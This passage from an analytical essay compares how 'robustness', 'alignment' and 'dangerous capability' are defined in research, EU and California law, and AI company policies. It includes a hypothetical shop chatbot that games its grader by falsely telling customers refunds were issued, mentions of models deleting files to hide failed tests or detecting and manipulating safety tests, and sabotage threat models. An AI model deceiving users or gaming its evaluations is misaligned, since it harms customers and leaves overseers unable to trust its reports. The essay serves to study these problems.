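Lawyers also disagree about which dangers "robustness" covers. Computer-vision researchers often use the word to mean resistance to attacks. By contrast, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15 as using "robustness" for accidents and "cybersecurity" for deliberate attacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets "robustness" in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately tries to subvert its safeguards,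 though it also recognises a non-adversarial kind.

Whether resistance to attack counts as cybersecurity or robustness could affect what a provider has to test. Under the AI Act's *Recital 77*, a provider that meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products should also count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The recital keeps the requirements for robustness and accuracy separate. If resistance to attack belongs under cybersecurity, as Nolte and colleagues think, a provider may be able to show compliance through those general rules. If it belongs under robustness, the provider needs other evidence, perhaps a test of the kind RobustBench uses.

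### Standards and checklists

The Act leaves most of the detail to technical standards. According to Tamponi and colleagues, by late 2025 the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a technical report on neural networks from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. They say it defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, which the classifier in the table above lacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a later ISO definition that refers to a variety of circumstances. A real system could meet that definition, but so could a poor one if the circumstances were easy enough.

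The rest of the ISO/IEC report is more useful than its definition because it supplies the measure and the comparison that Article 15 lacks. It lists possible measures, including accuracy and recall (the share of true cases that a system catches), and describes statistical methods for comparing performance on disturbed and undisturbed data. Copyright keeps the standard from being freely available, and Tamponi and colleagues note that researchers often use other definitions as a result. An outsider may also have to pay to trace the word "robustness" from the law back to a test.

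*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) derives a set of checks from Article 15 that compliance teams and auditors could use, some of them based on an auditors' manual. One check is whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases". Others are whether someone monitors changes in the incoming data and whether engineers have injected faults to see what happens. These checks are much more exact than Article 15 about the conditions a system may face. But as they are worded, a company could apparently pass just by running the tests, whatever the results.

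*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for a narrower group, providers of language-model systems for hiring. Those on cybersecurity cover which quantitative indicators the provider considered and which thresholds on them "indicate an appropriate level". The provider chooses both the indicators and the thresholds, so a provider with a weak system can set a low threshold. Even so, a stated threshold, such as 40%, gives an inspector something more specific to question than the word "appropriate". *COMPL-AI Framework* leaves the provider less choice by linking "robustness and predictability" to existing benchmarks for language models.

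Some of the seven parts of a technical claim are missing from the law but reappear in the standard or the checklist, so the parts are not lost one by one as the word "robustness" moves from research to practice.

| Text | Parts it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard entry | System, conditions, comparison, measure and some of the uncertainty | A required level, and anyone who must act on it |
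| Article 15 | System and conditions in general terms; the provider must act | Measure, comparison and uncertainty; the level is only "appropriate" |
| ISO/IEC report | Measures, and a comparison with undisturbed data | A required level, and anyone who must act on it |
| Audit checks | Conditions | A score the system must reach |
| Hiring questions, on cybersecurity | Measure and level, as blanks for the provider to fill in | Any fixed value for either |
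| IBM's principle | System, loosely | Everything else |

### The case for a broad word

This does not mean that legislators should have put an ε into Article 15. The limit of 8/255 makes sense for images, but a system that reads job applications has no colour values to shift. Even within medicine, one number would not suit every system. Tamponi and colleagues compare two classifiers that detect disease in images. The first detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of attack. The second detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups were testing robustness, but neither would have learned much from the other's test.

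A robustness number in a statute would also become outdated. MeanSparse's robustness score fell two points when someone tried a different attack, and parliaments can't amend a law each time that happens.

Tamponi and colleagues accept the need for a general law but object that the standards below it are too general as well. The Commission asked the standards bodies for at least a range of technical options that providers could assess for their own systems. Its research centre wanted a small number of requirements for every sector that would still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible. Until the standards become more specific, providers must interpret "robustness" themselves, which invites arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. Tamponi and colleagues propose that every assessment specify what should stay stable ("robustness of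 what") and which disturbances it should withstand ("robustness to what"). General standards would define the shared terms, and standards for each field would list the relevant disturbances and tests.

Agreeing on terms is a popular idea in AI security too. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and include harmonised terminology in their agenda, though it is not among the ten areas scored highest for importance. A common definition would help only up to a point, because the kidney and tuberculosis researchers would still need different tests even if they adopted the same definition.

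This defence of broad wording suits legislators better than companies, because a law has to cover systems its drafters will never see, whereas a company knows its own products. IBM's principle may have to be general, but documentation for a particular product does not. Readers can't tell from IBM's sentence about "robust" AI whether its writers were thinking of attacks, accidents or unfamiliar data, or whether they took the word from research, EU guidelines or ordinary English.

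### A promise with a comparison in it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps more of the technical meaning. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The guards are separate models that screen conversations for forbidden content, and the Constitutional Classifiers were the company's first version.

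The promise specifies a system, a company that must act and, unusually, a comparison. It rules out quietly replacing the guards with a cheaper, weaker filter. If a new version let through twice as many attacks as the first one in the same test, Anthropic would struggle to claim it had kept the promise.

But the policy doesn't specify that test. It could measure the share of forbidden requests that get through or the hours a skilled tester needs to get past the guards, and a new version might do better on one measure and worse on the other. The choice of attacks matters as much as the measure. Robustness rankings of image classifiers change with the attack, and there is no obvious reason why text filters should behave differently. A new guard could be "at least as robust" as the first version against the attacks of 2025 but not against those of 2026.

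Using an old system as the fixed point of comparison creates another problem. As attackers learn, the first version will probably stop fewer of them, and a safeguard that only matched it would get worse at the same rate without breaking the promise. Anthropic addresses this with a separate, more ambitious goal that a developer should make a strong argument that its models do not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The company expects to meet that goal but declines to guarantee it, citing "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic sensibly makes a firm promise about its own filter and only a forecast about the danger, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the promise for a claim about the danger.

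The missing parts may appear in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company issues every three to six months and which must discuss how effective the safeguards are. Anthropic says it will also publish changes to these protections there. Outside checks are weaker because the policy's roughly annual third-party review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards work. In practice, Anthropic both chooses the test and judges the result, since its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

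Anthropic could easily make the comparison checkable by running the first and current versions of its safeguards against the same attacks, some old and some new, and publishing both success rates with the number of attempts. It could keep the attacks secret, since publishing them would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

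## Alignment: comparing research definitions with company usage

Researchers have no agreed test for alignment like the one they use to rank image classifiers by robustness. They also disagree about whether "alignment" describes what a system is trying to do, how well its training worked, or whose values it serves, so a company can follow one research definition closely and contradict another.

### Motives, training and values

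In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers usually call this intent alignment. The definition concerns the system's motives, which nobody can observe directly. A system that misreads a date and books the wrong flight can still be aligned in this sense. It would not be aligned if it booked the right flight only because it expected someone to check.

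A year later Evan Hubinger and colleagues divided the problem according to where training can go wrong. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches the designers' goal, and inner alignment means that the goal the model learns matches the training objective. Suppose a company wants accurate summaries and rewards a model for summaries that raters like. If raters prefer confident summaries to accurate ones, outer alignment fails, however well the model learns. If raters reward only accuracy, but the accurate summaries in training were all short, the model may learn to aim for brevity instead. Inner alignment would then fail without affecting the training scores, because both goals earn the same score until a document needs a long summary.

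Scholars of governance often ask instead whether a system serves the values of the society around it, which Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, calls sociotechnical alignment. A recommendation algorithm can do exactly what its owner intended and still harm the public if the owner's business is exploitative. Wa Nkongolo contrasts sociotechnical alignment with technical alignment, a system's capacity to "faithfully execute the intentions of its operator". This already differs from Christiano's definition, under which an assistant that tries to do what its operator wants is aligned even if it does it badly. The reference to motive was lost between two research texts, without any company's involvement.

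These differences partly follow a split between two research communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. Co-authorship doesn't measure what researchers mean by "alignment", so Roytburg and Miller rely on their reading of the literature for that. But the figures suggest that "alignment" is a poor boundary object in Star's sense, since safety and ethics researchers have few occasions to carry results between the loose meaning they share and the exact meaning each community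 uses.

### Whether the word is empty

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" resembles an empty signifier, an idea they take from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. Laclau linked such words to power because each group can try to pass off its own meaning of an undefined term as the universal one. They quote papers that promise to align AI with "human values" or "what humans want", and list more than a dozen rival targets, including people's standards, motives, goals, expectations and stated, revealed or idealised preferences. Few people would object to any of these, so authors can use "alignment" without saying whose values they mean.

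Developers have to make their definition of alignment specific when training begins, because the people who rate the model's answers for training data must be told what to look for. Kirk and colleagues propose that developers state two choices openly. One is whether raters judge something broad, such as which answer is better, or specific traits, such as honesty. The other is whether raters must follow a detailed definition of each trait or may apply their own. Disagreement between raters is an error to reduce if the definition is fixed, but it shows how people differ if raters use their own understanding. Kirk and colleagues found one paper that, on a single page, called the evaluation of summaries subjective and discussed averaging out disagreement as "noise".

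This remedy would show who had chosen the values, though it would not settle which values are right. For example, in one case that Kirk and colleagues classify, a Google team gave its raters a definition of safety based on objectives derived from Google's AI Principles. Here company principles shaped a research measure, rather than the other way around, so a later policy that cited the research would partly be citing the company's own view.

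The Google case also suggests that the problem with "alignment" is closer to too many meanings than to none. Every team that trains a model on ratings has to produce some exact version of alignment, even if the general term doesn't specify which one.

Kirk and colleagues argue from selected examples, whereas *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) provides counts. Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the main archive of research on language technology. They used keywords, automatic sorting and three human readers to narrow these to 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways, and these papers fell into seven groups.

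| What the papers treat alignment as | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Satisfying people's preferences, usually as shown by ratings | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping to safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting particular users | 25 |
| Transferring good behaviour to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in conversation | 17 |

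Software grouped the papers by the vocabulary in their abstracts, so the groups are a better guide to what the papers discuss than to how they define alignment. The human readers separately labelled each paper's goal for a system, most often as "underspecified". They read only titles and abstracts, and some of the papers may well define their goal later. But when Dönmez and Falenska read all the papers on values, morals and culture more closely, they found that "values" could mean survey answers, ranked rules, safety standards or patterns in a model's internal activity. Their sample leaves out alignment research without a social focus, so it cannot show whether specialists in inner alignment are any more consistent.

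"Alignment" therefore had no settled research meaning for companies to loosen. Kirk and colleagues described the confusion in 2023, the year before OpenAI published its first Model Spec, and company laboratories had written some of the papers they discuss. A fair comparison requires identifying which research meaning a company's text resembles and checking whether the text keeps to that meaning throughout.

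### OpenAI's definitions

In August 2026, after a security incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described alignment as "the work of making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". This definition uses "behave" where Christiano's uses "trying". The oversight condition is a useful addition because people can at least observe whether a model accepts correction.

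The same post lists alignment as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring and security, and says that it reduces the likelihood of "harmful or unauthorized actions". Preventing harm is different from following the operator's intent, since an operator can intend harm. The distinction matters because OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". Of the seven parts of a technical claim, the post supplies a system and an action, but no measure of alignment, no level that would be enough and no person who decides. OpenAI may well have all three internally, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had resumed the run too early.

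The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec is closer to Christiano's definition. It centres on five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, meaning "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, adds that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

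The phrase "human intent" doesn't specify which human. OpenAI addresses this with a chain of command. The company sets the outer limits, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example in which a developer has told a model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. A compliant model writes only one, so being faithful to human intent here means following the developer's instruction instead of the user's request.

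OpenAI has also rejected alignment with society's values as a goal for its models to pursue by themselves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim, and that a model should follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. If a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and demanding an ethical justification first would break the Spec. OpenAI reasons that it would otherwise be judging morality on everyone's behalf. The 2026 revision keeps this position. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning against models that decide for themselves what a person truly wants or what "future society should choose". Wa Nkongolo would presumably call a model that wrote the tobacco plan misaligned, but OpenAI's position is not empty, because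 it is specific enough to disagree with.

The Model Spec does much of what Kirk and colleagues asked for by naming and defining specific traits and giving examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies. OpenAI wants the text to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". The company also describes much of the drafting as "translation", meaning simplifying existing work without losing its intent. Callon would have doubted that this is possible, since on his account restating a claim always changes the interests tied to it.

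### From what drives a model to what it does

Measuring alignment turns a claim about motives into a claim about behaviour. Guo and Wolfe used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. Another model graded each reply from 1 to 7, and replies that scored 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to between 82% and 89% for models in the GPT-5 series. They caution that part of the rise is to be expected because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models, but they conclude that the results reflect "genuine alignment improvements".

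The test is much more exact than the August post because it specifies the systems, the conditions, the measure and a comparison. However, it measures whether a visible reply fits a written rule, mostly in everyday conversations with no attempt to trick the model. A model trying to satisfy its grader could score as well as one trying to help. Guo and Wolfe list only limitations of coverage, such as the lack of images and of tasks in which the model acts on its own, and do not mention motives.

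OpenAI concedes in its March essay on the Model Spec that a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons" and then behave differently in new situations, which is essentially the worry about inner alignment. The same essay presents a chart of the test results as evidence of "genuine and broad improvements in model alignment". Someone who sees only the chart on a slide misses the qualification and sees a score for obedience labeled as alignment.

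Mowshowitz noticed a similar change in the Spec's list of risks. By his account, the older version distinguished "misaligned goals" from "execution errors", and the new one covers both with "failures originating with GPT". He would have kept the distinction, with good reason. A model that deletes the wrong file by mistake may need better training on files, while a model that deletes it to hide a failed test needs a different remedy and probably closer supervision. The document still addresses motives, however. Mowshowitz reports a new section that instructs the model to support correction and shutdown and to flag any evidence that it is misaligned.

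### Anthropic's definitions

Anthropic covers alignment in two documents. One of them, its constitution, describes the character it hopes the model will have, and Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Character is closer to motive than rule-following is, but a model with good character might refuse an operator whom an intent-aligned model would obey.

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is more cautious about what anyone can know. Its entry headed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" can apply to a model that is not misaligned. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act autonomously and deceptively. It must also be plausible that such a system could, if directed towards that goal, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe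 much more likely. By contrast, a requirement from before the policy's latest rewrite, which Anthropic described in February 2026, referred to "models pursuing misaligned goals".

It makes sense to define the entry by opportunity because an auditor can check which systems a model can reach far more easily than what it is trying to do. Precautions that start only after someone has proved bad motives would also start too late. Anthropic asks developers to argue that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, that argument can rest mainly on the limits of what a model is able to do. Evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage becomes important later, as the risk grows harder to rule out. A company could therefore satisfy the entry for some time without any evidence about its model's goals, which a hurried reader would not expect from the heading.

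For systems able to automate most of a company's research, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their models have not acquired "dangerous goals" in training, "or are otherwise unlikely to autonomously cause catastrophic harm". Because of the "or", developers can offer a prediction about behaviour instead of a finding about goals. At that stage Anthropic also plans to use interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, in alignment assessments of its own models. If interpretability methods become reliable, they may be the best hope of testing a claim about motives without relying on behaviour alone.

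### The ordinary business sense

In most offices, "aligned" means consistent. AI developers use it this way too, sometimes in documents that also use the technical sense. Anthropic notes that its policy on reporting violations "aligns with RSP Version 3.0", the framework it supports. OpenAI writes that when a model's behaviour departs from the Model Spec, it may adjust the behaviour or the Spec "to bring them into alignment". That is reasonable for a document the company revises often, but in this sense a company can improve alignment by editing a text, without changing the model.

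A company that buys its AI from someone else has even less reason to think about motives or training objectives. A retailer's policy might read, "All use of AI must align with our values and business objectives." This sentence governs employees, and would make equal sense if "AI" were replaced with "social media" or "company cars". It doesn't dilute Christiano's definition, because businesses already used the word "align" in this sense. Some of the research that Dönmez and Falenska reviewed similarly treats alignment as compliance with an organisation's stated values.

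If a supplier advertises a model as "aligned" based on test results, but the retailer's checklist uses the word to refer to company values, a buyer may tick the box without noticing the difference. The buyer could avoid this by asking what the supplier tested and against which document.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose an online shop selling gas heaters commissions a customer-service model. The shop instructs it to handle orders and refunds and to refuse questions about law, medicine and product safety. During training, an automated grader gave points for every conversation that ended without a complaint. The model learned to tell customers that their refund was on its way, whether or not it had issued one. OpenAI and others call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving the intended outcome. Engineers corrected the grader and continued training. In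 tests, the released model now obeys its instructions, including refusing every listed topic.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Is the model aligned? |
|---|---|
| Trying to do what the operator wants | Unknown, since it may be obeying only because obedience now scores well |
| Outer alignment | Not at first, because the grader rewarded silence from customers instead of refunds; perhaps since the correction |
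| Inner alignment | Unclear, since it may have learned the shop's rules or a general habit of pleasing graders |
| Agreement with society's values | Depends on whether the shop's instructions are fair to customers |
| OpenAI's August definition | Apparently yes now, though OpenAI counts reward hacking as misaligned behaviour |
| Compliance with a written specification | Yes, on the cases tested |
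| Consistency with the shop's values and goals | Yes, as far as its managers can see |

This model seems more aligned when alignment is defined by visible behaviour and company goals than when it is defined by motives. A manager, an auditor and a researcher using different definitions could all report honestly on it and give the shop's directors different answers.

Inner alignment is the hardest row to fill in. While the grader was faulty, a model that aimed for complaint-free conversations was doing what the training objective rewarded, so the fault lay in the objective. Correcting the grader fixed the objective but could not show what the model had learned from the earlier training. Engineers could look for clues by giving the model tasks where helping the customer and pleasing the grader require different actions, and by varying whether it has reason to think anyone will grade the conversation.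 A good result would not prove that the model had the right motives, though a bad one would be strong evidence that it did not.

### Whether an aligned system is a safe one

Safety engineers have an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of alignment. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with meeting requirements. In engineering, a requirement describes what someone wants a system to do, and Khlaaf classifies value alignment as one. Safety means preventing harm to people, property or the environment, including harm from a system that does exactly what its makers wanted.

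Khlaaf uses a self-driving car to show how a system requirement differs from a safety requirement. A system requirement might be that the car moves into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers arrive at the safety requirement by asking who could be hurt while the car carries out the system requirement. In Khlaaf's view, treating alignment as safety lets developers skip that question, which they need to ask even when their intentions are good, because a complex system can cause harm that nobody foresaw.

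In the heater shop example, a customer writes that the new heater smells of gas. Product safety is on the list of refused topics, so the model declines to discuss it. The model has done what its operator asked and met its specification, but the customer may be in danger. An engineer who had started with the hazards would have added a rule that the model must always tell such customers to leave the building and call the emergency number.

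Defenders of intent alignment can accept all this and still argue that motives matter more as systems act on their own. Nobody can write a rule in advance for every action open to a model that works unsupervised for days. OpenAI has observed that the persistence that makes such models useful also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions, and that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss these actions. Motives also affect how far anyone can trust a safety test, because a model, unlike brakes, may behave differently during a test. Anthropic declines to guarantee its expectations about sabotage because AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

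This reply shows that safety engineering needs some evidence about what drives a model. If the shop added the rule about gas and the model followed it in a hundred test conversations, that would reassure an engineer who assumed the model behaves the same way with real customers. If the model had once learned to deceive customers to please its grader, the shop would have to test that assumption too. The reply does not show that an aligned model is safe, as OpenAI implicitly concedes by listing monitoring and security as separate safeguards.

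## Dangerous capability: comparing evaluation research with company thresholds

A dangerous capability should be easier to test for than alignment, because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of what the model is trying to do. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed that developers test whether a model has abilities that could lead to extreme harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone acquire weapons, and separately test whether it is inclined to use them. They argued that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned.

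People at these companies helped to write the research definition, so their policy staff are unlikely to have misunderstood it. Differences between the companies' thresholds more likely reflect choices about what to measure, what to compare it with and how much is too much.

### From a test score to a risk

Many thresholds express danger as uplift, the difference a model makes compared with what people could do otherwise. If 10% of novices complete a task with only the internet, and 15% complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is five percentage points, or 1.5-fold. Both figures depend on what the comparison group uses. If that group had last year's chatbot, the same model might show no uplift. The choice between a difference and a ratio also matters, since a rise from one in a million to two in a million doubles the chance of success but adds only one in a million.

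*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected the main trials for biological weapons. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans people made with the internet alone and those they made with a language model as well. In Anthropic's trials, which scored written laboratory protocols, Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold level the company had set in advance. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small and reported without margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be chance. Doubling the score of a written protocol is also different from doubling someone's chance of making a weapon.

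A test score can overstate a capability because most tests measure a substitute for it. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. But the experts can also work in a laboratory, which the test doesn't measure, and Anterola and colleagues find little evidence so far that models help much with the whole process of making and using a weapon.

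Scores can also understate a capability. In a simulated attack on a company's network, models performed up to 59% better when testers let them process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million, and performance had not levelled off. A model may also recognise a test and hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people will eventually get a model to do. In its newer governance framework, OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove it has. The company bases its final decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

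Even an accurate measure of a model's capability does not determine its risk. The same model poses different risks depending on whether anyone can download its weights, the public can use it behind a filter, or only vetted customers have access. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what else they would need, and how well their targets defend themselves. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many company thresholds rely solely on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to real-world evidence.

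### What a model can do, or what harm it adds

OpenAI defines two cyber levels by what a model can do. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies given only a general goal. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

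This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still using these levels in September, when its *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time.

Google DeepMind defines its cyber level by an outcome. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the level if it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds lower warning levels for some risks, but not for cyber attacks.

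As Anterola and colleagues point out, one model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that could break into a well-run company's network unaided, but at such a cost that few criminals would bother, would have the ability OpenAI describes but add little harm. A model that only writes convincing scam messages in forty languages might add far more harm without automating attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI lists its examples after the word "including", so it could still count the scam-writing model as High, but the wording doesn't require it to.

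Engineers can test before release whether a model can break into a network, but the result tells them little about how much damage would follow. Added harm is closer to what the public cares about, but no laboratory test measures it directly. Applying Google DeepMind's level also requires a figure for "severe", which its wording does not give.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Compared with |
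|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Nothing specified |
| Google DeepMind | Add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Let a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them | Other public research and tools |
| Meta, one of several | Automate a complete attack on a well-protected corporate network | The black-market price of such an attack, or the time it takes |
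| Magic, one of several | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold | The cost without the model |

Jackson and colleagues collected the wording of cyber thresholds from Amazon, Meta and Magic, a developer of coding models. Magic's threshold, a tenfold cut in cost, is unusually exact, and someone could test it by paying professional security testers to look for flaws with and without the model. Anthropic's scaling policy no longer has a cyber threshold, though Jackson and colleagues note that the company's separate compliance framework sets out tiers of cyber risk.

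Legal documents can add detail to the policies behind them. When OpenAI restated its High level as "Tier 2" in the governance framework, it added that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The older text specifies neither uplift nor who receives it. An assessor now knows whose abilities to consider, although the new wording still leaves out what a small organisation could do without the model.

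### How much harm is severe

A capability threshold usually refers to some level of harm that the capability could lead to. The texts set this level very differently.

| Text | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, as examples of extreme harm | Tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
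| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, "catastrophic risk" | No figure; harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" |

If "thousands" means at least two thousand, OpenAI's threshold is about forty times California's in people harmed and at least two hundred times in dollars. An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but not as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework because that risk does not fit its criteria for severe harm.

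Anthropic does not adopt any statutory definition of "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its "plain meaning" and deals with California's definition in a separate compliance document. This is defensible, because nobody can say how many deaths correspond to the destabilisation of global systems, and a company that reasons about such events gains little from a cutoff at 50. But outsiders then have no figure they can use to show that Anthropic has misjudged a risk, and anyone who reads both documents has to remember that the term means something different in each.

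Companies can also change a legal definition when they restate it. In one sentence of its governance framework, OpenAI gives California's threshold as more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in losses, leaving out serious injuries. An accident that badly injured 80 people and killed nobody would count under the law but not under that sentence. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI includes all catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so the omission probably has no legal effect, but it could mislead an employee who reads only the summary.

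### Comparing a model with a world that already has AI

To reach OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a fixed baseline. A model reaches it if it lets a well-funded team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Amazon compares models with other public tools, so its baseline rises every year as those tools improve.

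If each new model is compared only with the one before it, the risk people tolerate can creep upward without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose that AI already creates a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, and that each new release raises the existing chance by a tenth. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), yet every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Someone who compared the tenth model with the ninth would see only the latest tenth and miss the total increase, which a comparison with a world without AI would show.

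Developers do compare their models with others already available, usually when deciding which safeguards are enough. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models, among other factors, when judging whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful rival's, but they could come close. The condition about overall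 risk protects less than it appears to, because the rival's release has already increased that risk.

Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to acknowledge significant risk in absolute terms, even where the company itself adds little to it, though this requirement doesn't limit the total. If the comparison with other developers is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

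Comparing a new model with existing ones has a legitimate use. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another one may protect nobody, and a company deciding on a single release needs to know that. Fixed baselines also become outdated. A novice in 2026 has better tools than were available in 2021, so a new model can reach OpenAI's High level while offering little that free models don't. But people deciding how much risk to accept from the whole industry need to know the total risk AI has added, which a comparison with existing models can't show. Companies could easily publish comparisons with both existing models and a fixed baseline.

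### A threshold that keeps its measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a policy can keep technical detail. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automation.

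Anthropic's policy quantifies "dramatic acceleration" as double the rate of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. A footnote works through an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and more efficient methods make each unit of it go three times as far, effective computing power grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate therefore means 81-fold growth in one year instead of 9-fold.

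Without the footnote, many readers would presumably double nine and get 18. An 18-fold increase is only about 1.3 years of normal progress (9^1.3 ≈ 18), so a manager who used that figure would declare the threshold crossed much too early. Anthropic also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

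Progress must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, so a doubling that came from buying more chips would not count.

The policy still does not specify which index of AI capabilities to use, and Anthropic judges the result itself. The comparison also gets harder as AI does more of the research, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without it. Still, the threshold is specific enough that people who disagree about whether a model has crossed it know what they are disagreeing about.

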